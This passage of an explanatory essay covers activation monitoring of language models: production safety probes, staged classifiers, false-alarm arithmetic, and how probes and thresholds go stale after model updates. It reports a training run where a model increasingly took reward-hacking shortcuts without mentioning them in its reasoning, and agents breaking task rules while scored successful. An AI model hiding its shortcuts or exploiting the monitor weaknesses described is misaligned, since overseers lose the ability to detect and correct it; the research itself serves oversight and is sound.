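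However, the models did not follow them equally often or fail in the same way. A failure classifier had an average AUROC of 0.877 on the model it was trained on and 0.786 on the others, and only 0.56 for one pair of models on airline tasks.

The models also had the same tools, and the tools define the states, so some agreement was inevitable. To show that the software matters more than the model, an experiment would have to vary both, for example by giving one model the same tasks with different prompts and a different way of calling the tools. If the conclusion is right, it limits what we can learn about a network from such a state machine, because one that fits four different networks almost equally well mostly describes their shared working environment.

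### Grouping runs by their risk of failure

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds its states to predict later failure. It uses runs from four benchmarks, covering 39 models, and labels each partial run by whether it failed within a chosen number of further steps. It learns to sort each step into one of 16 or 32 event types that help to predict failure, without anyone deciding what the types mean. A small recurrent network takes these events as input and updates the estimated risk of failure after each step. The method uses only the log, not the agent's activations.

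A second program turns the same events into a finite-state machine. It merges two partial runs if their failure rates are similar and stay similar after any further event they share. This resembles the grouping rule of computational mechanics, except that the only future outcome it considers is failure.

One example is a customer-service agent trying to restore picture messaging on a phone. A successful run checked the network mode and fixed the problem. A failed run began with the same steps, then called a tool that didn't exist and repeated its repairs without changing the network mode. The monitor gave its first warning at step 13 of 20, and the state machine shows the run returning to the same high-risk state at step 19.

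The recurrent network caught between 56.1% and 93.0% of failing runs, depending on the benchmark, with a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 10% of successful runs. The finite-state machines averaged 5 to 32 states and kept 90.9% of the recurrent network's score for ranking risky moments above safe ones. Huang and colleagues have not measured performance on new tasks or agents.

They also found a state that was too coarse. They added a rule that the agent should look something up between any two changes it makes, then divided the runs in this state according to the rule.

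| Runs in the same state | Chance of failing within three steps |
|---|---|
| No lookup is due | 9.8% |
| Made a change and has not yet looked anything up | 15.8% |
| Made two changes with no lookup between them | 30.8% |

The original machine gave all of these runs a risk of 13.8%, and the counter's "below 3" label had the same fault. Adding the rule as a second component improved the machine's ranking score from 0.457 to 0.510. This short rule came from human knowledge and supplied memory that the program had not found in the data.

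The state machine can also help find bad behaviour that didn't lead to failure. Huang and colleagues checked five rules about retail orders, such as refunding the right account. Of 265 runs that the benchmark counted as successes, 21 broke at least one rule. They confirmed each case in the original log, because merging states can create paths that no agent ever took.

### From behaviour to mechanism

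A state machine built from written reasoning can contain only what the model wrote. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warned that this text can omit what influenced the answer. A training run at Google shows how these omissions can grow. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The shortcuts were a form of reward hacking, in which a model gets a good grade without doing the task properly.

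*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Words related to hacking became 61% less common, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the reasoning was not available for grading, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often throughout, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

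As a rough calculation, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in some set of tasks at the start and 126 at the end. Its reasoning would have mentioned 89 of the first 100 but only 80 of the later 126, so a state machine with a state for "taking a shortcut" would show shortcuts becoming rarer when they had become more common. The result comes from a small run, separate from any production model, and Dragan and Popa give it as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. But even before the penalty had any effect, about one shortcut in nine went unmentioned.

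Logs of tool calls don't have quite this problem, because the calls are the actions themselves. But a log can still omit the reason for an action. An agent that opens a file to read the instructions and one that opens it to copy the answers may leave the same symbol in the log.

Activations might supply the missing information. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reports in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) that probes can detect a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. Chang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *PRISM*, note that researchers usually study either the sequence of written steps or the activations within one step, and propose a way to analyse both together. A state machine built from both could distinguish two runs whose logs look the same but whose activations differ. To show that this difference is part of the mechanism, researchers would need to perform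 an interchange intervention, swapping the relevant activations between the two runs while keeping the existing text fixed, and find that the next steps change as the state machine predicts.

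## How much of this can be done while the model is running?

A monitor that recognises states while the model is writing has only a fraction of a second per token. The difficulty in recording everything for later is the amount of data. A model with 80 layers and activations 8,192 numbers wide produces 655,360 numbers per token, or 1.3 megabytes at 2 bytes each. Kimi K3 produces about the same. At 10,000 tokens a second, that makes 13 gigabytes a second, or more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes) a day. These figures count one activation per layer and leave out attention patterns and MLP neurons.

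### Copying activations out of a running model

Language models run on GPUs, processors with fast but limited memory of their own. Saved activations have to travel to the computer's main memory over a slower link, and a model that waits for each transfer slows down badly. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, describe a tool called DMI-Lib that avoids most of the waiting:

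1. At chosen points in the model, it copies the activation into a reserved area of the GPU's memory. This is quick because the data doesn't leave the GPU.
2. The model carries on with its next calculation.
3. Meanwhile, a separate process moves the copies to main memory in batches.
4. It labels each copy with its request, token and position in the model, and saves it.

DMI-Lib added 0.4% to 6.8% to the running time of three open models with 4 to 14 billion weights when they processed fixed batches of prompts, and about 6% on average when requests arrived at a moderate rate, as they would from users. The standard hooks in PyTorch, the software in which many open models are written, added 34% to 60% with seven recording points per layer.

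The overhead stays low only while the link keeps up. A model produces activations fastest when it reads a prompt, because it processes many tokens at once. When Yu and colleagues recorded 325 points during this phase, including the attention patterns, the work took about seven to eight times as long as usual. Reserving more GPU memory only delayed the slowdown. Users then have to record fewer points, accept the delay or skip some requests. In one test, skipping requests cut the added time from 692% to 56%. Skipping the newest requests first makes older ones more likely to have complete records. Anyone studying transitions would probably prefer a few complete runs to many with gaps.

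Copying can also change the computation slightly. At a few recording points, it makes the GPU round a number it would otherwise keep at higher precision. At most points, copying left the output identical to the last bit.

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations from a much larger model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which has about a trillion weights. Goodfire saved one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens, which took up about 33 terabytes after compression. A machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens a second, fast enough for ten such machines to finish in six hours. But the model was reading text prepared in advance, so it could process whole passages at once, which is much faster than generating one token at a time.

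For any analysis that can wait, replaying the text like this is usually better than saving activations live. The same weights and text give the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. Three billion tokens stored as 4-byte numbers take up 12 gigabytes, whereas saving activations from 80 layers at Goodfire's rate would take about 2.6 petabytes. If researchers keep the text and the exact version of the model, they can recompute the activations for the runs that turn out to matter.

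### What it costs to read one activation

A live monitor can avoid most of the copying by reading activations on the GPU and keeping only the result. For example, a probe turns 8,192 numbers into a single score. The overhead then depends on how much computation the reading takes. The table compares several methods on an illustrative model with 70 billion weights, which needs about 70 billion multiplications to process one token.

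| Method | Multiplications to read one activation | Compared with the model's own work on one token | Where laboratories report using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | about 8,000 | about a ten-millionth | live, along with slightly larger probes |
| Jacobian lens, list of 1,000 words | 8 million | 0.01% | research |
| Jacobian lens, vocabulary of 128,000 | 1.1 billion | 1.6% | research and audits |
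| Verbaliser writing 500 tokens | 35 trillion | 500 times as much | research and audits |
| Attribution graph | no fixed number | a separate analysis of each prompt | research and audits |

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the Jacobian lens, which lists the words an activation tends to make the model produce and uses one 8,192 × 8,192 matrix per layer. Applying the matrix takes 67 million multiplications, and scoring the whole vocabulary takes about a billion more because the vocabulary is so large. Reading 24 layers at every token would take about 38% as much computation as running the model. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, a research engineer's analysis of the computation required, estimates 45% for a model of the same shape.

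The same analysis describes a version that needs much less computation. If the monitor watches for a fixed list of words, the two steps reduce to one direction per word, which can be computed in advance. Each direction is in effect a linear probe and takes the same computation to run, but it needs no training on labelled examples. On GPT-2 medium, a small model, watching for 1,000 words at five layers added less than 2% to the model's own computation. Unlike the full lens, this version can't show a word that isn't on the list.

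A short list also makes the usual scoring misleading, because software normally converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%. If the list contains only violent words, some of them will get a large share even when the user asks about the weather, so the monitor has to use the raw scores.

The verbaliser is as large as the model it describes, so each token it writes takes as much computation as a token from that model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a single transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A company that used 5% more computation could have the verbaliser describe one activation for every 10,000 tokens.

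### Probes in commercial use

Probes are cheap enough to run on every token, and three of the largest laboratories have reported using them on their commercial models.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). The probes read activations from one middle layer as the model processes the user's prompt. The best ones were about as accurate as asking a language model to judge the prompt, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in the public versions of Gemini.

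*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that screens for content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its probe reads every layer and updates its score at each token while Claude writes. The training labels covered whole conversations, so if two conversations began with the same harmless paragraph and only one later became harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave more weight to tokens the probe already scored highly, so that it could treat the shared paragraph as harmless. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens during training to stop a single odd token from raising an alarm.

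The 50% score would have been a reasonable forecast, because half of the conversations that began this way became harmful. Cunningham and colleagues trained their system not to make such forecasts, because a system that blocks answers should not act on a harmless paragraph. A transition model, however, would have to make them.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol and Terra, the two more capable of the family's three models, run with activation classifiers for sensitive subjects. These classifiers can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it. OpenAI uses them alongside other protections, including training the models to refuse and monitoring accounts for suspicious patterns.

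Live readings can also help ordinary users. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Multi-Turn Neural Transparency*, built a chat window that shows how strongly a model's activations express six personality traits and updates after each turn. In a randomised study of 246 people, those who saw the display judged the chatbot's behaviour more accurately than those who didn't. A display that followed changes over the conversation also helped people judge the overall behaviour better than a fixed one did. Without a display, people became more confident as they chatted but no more accurate. The display shows that a trait has grown stronger, but people still have to work out why and whether it will continue.

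### What fast recognition leaves out

To train a probe, researchers have to choose what it should detect and find examples of it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that they can therefore do this only when they can already tell what the activations contain. For instance, nobody had a reason to build a probe for "the user's first language is Russian" until the verbaliser's descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6 suggested it.

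A probe also can't show what would happen if someone changed the activation it reads. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether writing "done" into Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations at "two" would make it stop early when counting to five. They would have to save the cache at that point and continue from it twice, once with the change and once without. Because the software picks tokens partly at random, one pair of runs proves little. Running each version a hundred times would mean generating 200 continuations to test one change at one token.

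Researchers can change a model's internal states while it is running. Goodfire strengthened and weakened features in Kimi K2 Thinking while the model was writing out its reasoning. But a single altered run doesn't show what the model would have written otherwise, so measuring the effect of the change still requires extra runs.

Using a transition model would take little computation by comparison. The two-state belief update takes only a handful of multiplications per symbol, and a finite-state machine such as those Huang and colleagues extracted from agent logs needs only a table lookup to find its next state. A monitor could easily run either alongside a language model. Finding a correct transition law and testing it with interventions takes far more computation, but researchers can do that in advance.

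### Why most alarms for rare events are false

Even a good probe can produce mostly false alarms when the event it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains the event, and the probe detects 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million conversations, 100 contain the event, and the probe detects 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the remaining 999,900. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms, or about 0.9%, are real.

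If p is the share of conversations with the event, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

Catching more of the 100 cases would hardly help, since a probe that caught all of them would raise the share to just 1.0%. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more, as the table shows for the same million conversations.

| False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
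|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

A rate of one in 10,000 is realistic for some kinds of misbehaviour. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had it write new final answers to past conversations with an earlier model and graded them automatically. From these grades, OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy. Deliberate deception by a model could be much rarer, or its rate may be unknown.

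The probe design that Kramár and colleagues at Google selected caught 91% of short cyberattack requests and wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack and these rates held in live use, about 1.3% of its alarms would be real. The probe also wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. Because real attacks are rare, Kramár and colleagues chose the alarm threshold by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

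Longer texts make false alarms more likely, since every extra token is another chance for one. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on harmless coding prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens and on attacks hidden in similarly long prompts.

| How the probe combines scores across tokens | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole prompt | 0.5% | 99% |
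| Add up the highest scores found anywhere | 82% | 0% |
| Average within windows of ten tokens, then take the highest window | 1.2% | 3% |

Averaging scores over the whole prompt dilutes a short attack until it is undetectable, while using the highest scores picks up stray peaks. The third design avoided both problems without any long prompts in its training data. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

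False alarms inconvenience users. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards can get in the way of harmless requests, and it lets people retry them on a less capable model. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on another system card, describes classifiers that send about 5% of use to a weaker model, although the vast majority of requests are not malicious. The commentary accepts this in exchange for access to the stronger model.

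### Letting cheap readers trigger slower checks

The usual way to deal with false alarms is to run a slower, more careful check on the conversations the probe flags. In the example above, the probe would flag 10,089 of the million conversations. Suppose the slower check confirms 95% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms. About 86 real cases and 100 false alarms remain, so about 46% of the final alarms are real, and the slower check has examined only about 1% of the conversations.

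Anthropic tested this arrangement on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without acting on the results. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The system then combined the two scores and would have refused 0.05% of requests, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of what the probe had flagged. But if one request in 10,000 were harmful, at most a fifth of those refusals would have been correct.

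According to Cunningham and colleagues, the arrangement used about 40 times less computation than their earlier method, which ran a language model on every exchange. Adding the probe cut computation roughly eightfold. The rest of the reduction came from an earlier two-stage version, newer models and better engineering.

Google's version uses two thresholds. The system accepts the probe's classification when the score is below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to a language model. When about 8% of cases went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either model alone, though the margins of error were wide. Sending more cases to the language model eventually made the results worse. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI's activation classifier pauses the answer, and a separate reasoning model then determines whether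 to allow it.

A second check helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If a chemistry student's question misleads both, the second check won't correct the false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a language model agreed less closely than those of two language models, even though all had learned from the same kind of data. Combining the probe with a language model also caught more harmful exchanges than combining two language models.

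The second stages at Anthropic and Google are language models that judge whether a text is harmful, not which internal state led to it. A laboratory could investigate the internal state with the other tools, for example by applying the Jacobian lens to every flagged conversation and the verbaliser to a few tokens in the most suspicious ones. It would have to use the verbaliser very selectively, because describing even 1% of all tokens would take five times as much computation as running the model.

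Staged checking also can't recover what the first stage misses. In the example, ten of the 100 real cases never reach the slower check. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's probe passes on far more traffic than the system refuses. An event that nobody built a probe for may not trigger a check. A laboratory could guard against this by examining some conversations at random, but rare events seldom turn up in a small sample. If it examined one conversation in 10,000, it would come across a one-in-10,000 event about once in 100 million conversations.

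## Do the extracted structures still hold after the model is updated?

A probe takes little compute to run on every token, but researchers build it for one set of weights, and developers change those weights often. Moonshot released a successor to Kimi K3 a little over three months after K3. A frozen probe is stale if an update has made it less accurate.

### How often frozen probes go stale

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then froze the probes and tested them after twelve kinds of model update. Five were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. The other seven were forms of fine-tuning, or further training, all using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones.

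The probes test for four properties of a prompt: whether it is harmful, whether the stakes are high, whether it contains personal information, and whether it is truly unsafe or only sounds unsafe. There were 2,520 tests in total, covering six layers with five probes per layer. A large drop is a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05.

| Update | Tests | Large drops | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (five kinds) | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
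| LoRA weights kept separate | 720 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA weights merged into the model | 720 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA on a quantized model | 240 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

All 1,680 fine-tuning tests use eight sets of LoRA weights, four per model, so the evidence is narrower than the number of tests suggests. Merging the LoRA weights into the model made almost no difference, so the second and third rows are nearly the same experiment.

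Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of tests, compared with 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high stakes and 8% for truly unsafe prompts. These figures include tests after quantization, which caused only 16 large drops in total, so at least 82% of the tests after fine-tuning must have shown a large drop for the personal information probes. Duan suggests that personal information is a fine detail, stored along directions that training easily disturbs. Some of the fine-tuning also taught the models to remove personal information, which probably changed the activations that these probes read.

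### The information survives but moves

When a probe performs worse after a model update, the model may still contain the information the probe was trained to detect. Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 of the tests, and these typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC.

For example, suppose harmful prompts have activations near (3, 1) and harmless ones near (1, 1), so a probe can separate them by the first number. If fine-tuning swaps the two numbers, harmful prompts move to (1, 3) and harmless ones stay at (1, 1). The first number is now 1 for both, so the old probe can no longer separate them, but a new probe could do so perfectly using the second number.

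Training a new probe takes labelled examples. The repair that Duan tested does without them:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and save both sets of activations.
2. Fit a map A that turns each new activation into the corresponding old one.
3. Apply A to each activation of the updated model, then use the old probe as before.

In a separate set of 216 tests, 111 probes needed repair, and this method repaired all of them. A probe passed if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70, which is a lenient standard, but the actual recovery was much better. Privacy probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted on mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes worse, so the repair depended on a real correspondence between the two models. The method also requires the old model, or activations saved from it.

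Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tried to prevent staleness instead. They described each activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of reference examples, called anchors, and trained the probe on those angles. After Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests, ordinary probes lost 5 to 8 points of AUROC on average, while anchored probes that combined six layers lost about 1 point or less. On the 3-billion-weight version, ordinary probes lost 8 to 10 points and the anchored ones lost 3 to 4.

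It is not clear that the anchors caused the improvement. Bakker and Louizos kept the anchors' activations from the original model, so an update that rotated all activations together would have changed the angles. Recomputing the anchors' activations with the updated model would keep the angles the same under such a rotation, but doing so sometimes made the results worse. Anchored probes that used one layer at a time also did worse than ordinary probes on the 7-billion-weight model. Much of the gain may therefore come from combining layers, and the comparison did not include an ordinary probe that read all six layers at once.

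The two studies report different results for one monitor, a probe that tells truly unsafe prompts from ones that only sound unsafe. The ordinary probes that lost 5 to 8 points were trained for this task on the same prompt collection as Duan's most stable probes. A probe that still works after one round of fine-tuning may not work after another with different training data.

### A fixed alarm threshold can fail on its own

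AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks prompts, but a monitor also needs an alarm threshold. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same, but many harmless prompts cross the threshold.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that updates to publicly released models can sharply raise a frozen probe's false-alarm rate. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the same probe and threshold to the next version of the model. In the worst of 18 cases, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, though the AUROC fell by only 0.006. A million harmless conversations would then produce about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000.

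The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 cases and changed by less than a factor of two in seven others. In the remaining case, an update to Mistral-7B-Instruct, it fell by about 95%, and the share of harmful prompts detected dropped from 74% to 37%. This failure is more dangerous than extra false alarms because a monitor that raises few alarms gives nobody a reason to investigate. Duan's criteria use only AUROC and would have flagged none of the 18 cases, so the 2% rate of large drops after quantization doesn't show that thresholds still work afterwards.

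The damage is easy to detect and mostly easy to fix. Shire and Kim stored the harmless prompts that had set the threshold and scored them again with the updated model. In one group of updates, the mean and spread of the new scores were enough to correctly identify 92% of damaged probes and 90% of undamaged ones. In the nine cases where they tried it, choosing a new threshold from the same prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to within 2% of its target on average. A new threshold doesn't guarantee the old detection rate, however. In the worst case above, the repaired monitor caught 35% of harmful prompts, down from 40% before the update.

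The label-free map does not reliably correct the probe's threshold. When the map was fitted in one common way, the false-alarm rate was still off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases tested. With another fitting method, it was off by that much in 13 of the 27. A probe repaired this way also needs a new threshold.

### The first fine-tuning often changes the most

Developers usually turn a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant through several stages of training. Several results suggest that the first stage moves a probe's direction more than later ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the directions used to detect whether a model is being tested were almost identical across three later stages of OLMo, an open family of models, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998. Their similarity to the base model's direction was 0.72 in the 7-billion-weight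 version and 0.83 in the 32-billion-weight one. Shire and Kim found that the false-alarm rate rose almost sixfold when an OLMo base model was first fine-tuned, although the prompt format also changed. Four later training steps, in OLMo and another family, changed the rate by less than a quarter.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, studied something closer to a state that a model has to maintain. The model reads a list assigning a task to each of several names, then some distracting text, and must say which task belongs to one of the names. On OLMo-2-7B, the first fine-tuning raised a probe's accuracy at reading the right task from 79% to 95%, and accuracy then levelled off. The model's errors fell from 194 to 58 out of 400, and further training reduced them only to 48.

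Later training isn't always harmless, since fine-tuning made many probes stale in Duan's tests even though the models were already assistants. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, can also make probes less accurate. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's tests, as one model learned to write code this way, the accuracy of a frozen probe for the assigned task fell from 86.4% to 71.4%. The accuracy of probes retrained at each checkpoint fell to 79.2%, so retraining recovered only about half of the loss, compared with 98% in Duan's tests. Some information may have become harder to read. But another of Ravulapalli and Chadha's analyses of code training found no clear trend in retrained probes, and they have not released everything needed to reproduce their results.

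### Carrying a reader to a different model

A new release may come from a fresh training run, with different layers and a different activation width. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, transferred three tools between 11 open models with 1 to 72 billion weights. For each of the 110 ordered pairs, they ran the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's.

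The first tool is a refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Adding it to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests. The second tool scores candidate answers by how likely they are to be correct, and the third is a probe for whether a review is positive. In the table, 100% means a tool carried over to the target model works as well as one built in that model.

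| Tool | Map fitted on ordinary questions | Map fitted on relevant prompts too |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction | 54% | 102% |
| Correctness, science questions | 16% | 88% |
| Correctness, common misconceptions | 77% | 98% |
| Sentiment probe (accuracy; target's own is 89.5%) | 81.7% | 89.6% |

For refusal, adding just 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts was enough. Random directions had almost no effect, so the map was transferring specific information.

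Armstrong and colleagues explain the difference between the columns by coverage. A map can learn how two models correspond only along directions in which its training data varies. Their coverage score c runs from 0, when the data doesn't vary along the tool's direction at all, to 1, when it covers that direction fully. If the two models correspond linearly, the angle θ between the carried tool and the target's own satisfies

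sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²),

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. Even in the best case of κ = 1, the average score for refusal with ordinary questions, 0.88, allows an error of up to 28 degrees. With relevant prompts the score rises to 0.995 and the limit falls to about 6 degrees.

Relevant prompts have to match what the tool reads. The ordinary questions already included 600 from the science test, but without the candidate answers that the correctness tool scores. The same should apply when repairing a monitor after an update, so a map fitted on everyday conversations may not help much with a probe for signs of a cyberattack.

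Transferring a tool from one model to another doesn't always save work. The same 32 prompts were enough to build a refusal direction from scratch in the target model that had 97% of the usual effect. The transfer still shows that a direction from one model can cause the same behaviour in another.

Anchors can carry probes from one model to another without fitting a map between them. Across several tasks, Bakker and Louizos preserved on average at least 85% of the probes' above-chance AUROC. But a transferred probe that predicted whether a maths solution would be correct reached only 52% on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, close to chance, while probes trained on that model reached about 79%. As with updates, the old probe can miss information that a probe trained on the new model reads easily.

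### Whether the mechanism survives too

A readout can also stay accurate after an update that changes how the state it reads evolves. If the six-value counter were retrained so that each "1" adds two instead of one, a parity probe would still tell odd from even perfectly. But a "1" would no longer flip the parity, so the old transition law would be wrong at each "1".

Most evidence about mechanisms comes from comparing circuits before and after training. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025), fine-tuning added and removed connections mainly in the middle layers and barely changed the early ones. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on questions where the prompt contradicts what the model has learned. The most important attention heads were largely the same in both versions. In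 each family, the two versions also shared about eight of their ten strongest connections, but only about 520 to 640 of the top 1,000. The same circuit can therefore look preserved or rewired depending on how many connections are compared, and some of the disagreement among weak connections may be noise in the ranking.

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cautions that two circuits can also share connections without doing the same job. Running one model version's circuit in the other is therefore a better test than comparing their connections.

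Circuits can change a lot when a model is trained further on new text. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) followed a Llama model with a billion weights through ten passes over new training data. The overlap between its current and original circuits for recalling facts fell sharply during the first pass and kept falling. By contrast, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found that a model with 124 million weights kept the same five induction heads, which help it continue repeated sequences, when its training switched to a different collection of web text. The new collection was similar to the old one, and continuing repeated sequences is useful for almost any text.

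Even a short stage of training can change how much a task depends on a circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examines circuits across checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, including one for completing sentences like "John and Mary went to the store, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This circuit's necessity, a measure of how much the task depends on it, was 50% to 70% for most of training. It was 9% to 13% after a final stage on selected data, which made up about 1% of training.

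To follow features through training, researchers need to know which feature in one version of a model corresponds to which in another. Sparse autoencoders trained separately on each version don't show this, because each learns its own list of features. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses crosscoders, which learn one shared list for several checkpoints and show which features persist, appear or disappear. It found that features tied to particular words or languages gradually gave way to more general ones. A shared list could show which feature labels still apply after an update, but a feature that persists may have new effects.

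Some attempts to follow a mechanism have found nothing clear. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for changes in how a model carries digits in addition. Neither changing a learned set of carry directions nor copying short stretches of the residual stream between checkpoints gave a simple account of what each checkpoint does. The paper notes that the carry may still be there in another form. Replaying written reasoning from one checkpoint in another clearly affected the answer, but the paper found no reliable evidence that later training changed how much it mattered which checkpoint had written the reasoning.

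### Testing whether two networks share an explanation

Comparing one explanation of the old model with one of the new model may settle little, since several incompatible explanations can fit a single network. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test that doesn't require writing down an explanation at all. It produces a score called congruity:

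1. For each network, find the components that don't matter for the task and alter them in different ways. The resulting variants should all share the original's explanation.
2. Check whether the first network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the second network. Similarity here means how well a linear map can convert one set of activations into the other.
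3. Do the same for the second network, and repeat with new variants.
4. If each network is always closer to its own variants, the score is 0. If the comparison goes each way equally often, the score is 1.

Sun and Toneva first tried it on networks with known algorithms. They wrote six programs to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and made 100 transformers for each program. Congruity was high between transformers that used the same program. It averaged 0.43 among the four programs that sort the list and 0.01 between those and the two that count.

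They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the "John and Mary" task, because earlier studies had found one circuit throughout the Pythia family and a different one in GPT-2. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and nobody knows why.

This is promising, but these experiments compared different networks, not one network before and after an update. An updated model usually starts out with almost the same activations as the old one, so it might score high even if training had changed one small but important step. The method also requires someone to find a circuit first, to identify which components don't matter. Its mathematical guarantees assume, among other things, that a linear map can roughly convert each layer's activations into the output and back.

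None of these studies tests a transition law across an update. A direct test would first map the new model's activations onto the old model's, so that the old labels apply. Researchers would then repeat the interventions that supported the original law, setting the new model to each state and checking whether the same states follow as before. If the labels still worked but different states followed, the readout would still be valid even though the transition law had changed.

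Nearly all the evidence also comes from small open models. The tests of frozen probes and thresholds used models with at most 9 billion weights, and the congruity tests used models with at most 2.8 billion. Armstrong and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion weights, but they transferred only directions and a probe, not features or circuits. Kimi K3 is almost 40 times larger than their largest model, and some layers of its successor no longer use the whole text. A law that depends on text from much earlier in a conversation could therefore hold in short conversations and fail in long ones, so a test of it would have to include both.

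## How close is an automated state-transition model of a whole mind?

Researchers have so far recovered transition laws only for single tasks or narrow kinds of record. The most ambitious proposals need one for a whole mind. June Ku's *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) describes how an AI could learn people's values from a complete causal model of their brains. The AI would find the decision algorithm that each brain implements and derive the person's values from it. Ku wrote the proposal as a computer program, but one that assumes unlimited computing power.

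### Matching a brain to an algorithm

A decision algorithm in Ku's sense describes a brain by its degrees of belief and its preferences, not by its neurons. Ku explains how to match the two in an outline of the theory, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*. An implementation function f translates each brain state into a state of the algorithm, and the requirement on it amounts to

f(T(b, x)) = D(f(b), x).

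Here T gives the brain's next state after state b and input x, and D gives the algorithm's next state. This is the same kind of consistency condition as in causal abstraction, with a brain in place of the network.

An algorithm with only one state always meets this condition, so Ku looks for the algorithm that best satisfies several further criteria. The algorithm should greatly compress the description of how brain states change, its probabilities should be coherent, its choices should serve its preferences, and it should explain as much of the brain as possible.

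The criteria about rationality matter because a transition law alone doesn't separate what people want from how good they are at getting it. Someone who always plays losing moves at chess may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play perfectly. Both descriptions predict the same moves. Assuming that people are rational favours the second description, which is usually wrong. The other criteria would have to correct this, for example by favouring a desire to win because it also explains why the person buys chess books.

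Ku also treats a person's present preferences as open to revision. The program would simulate every way the person could develop, give more weight to versions of the person that better meet their own standards for changing their values, and combine the results. It would then combine the values of different people.

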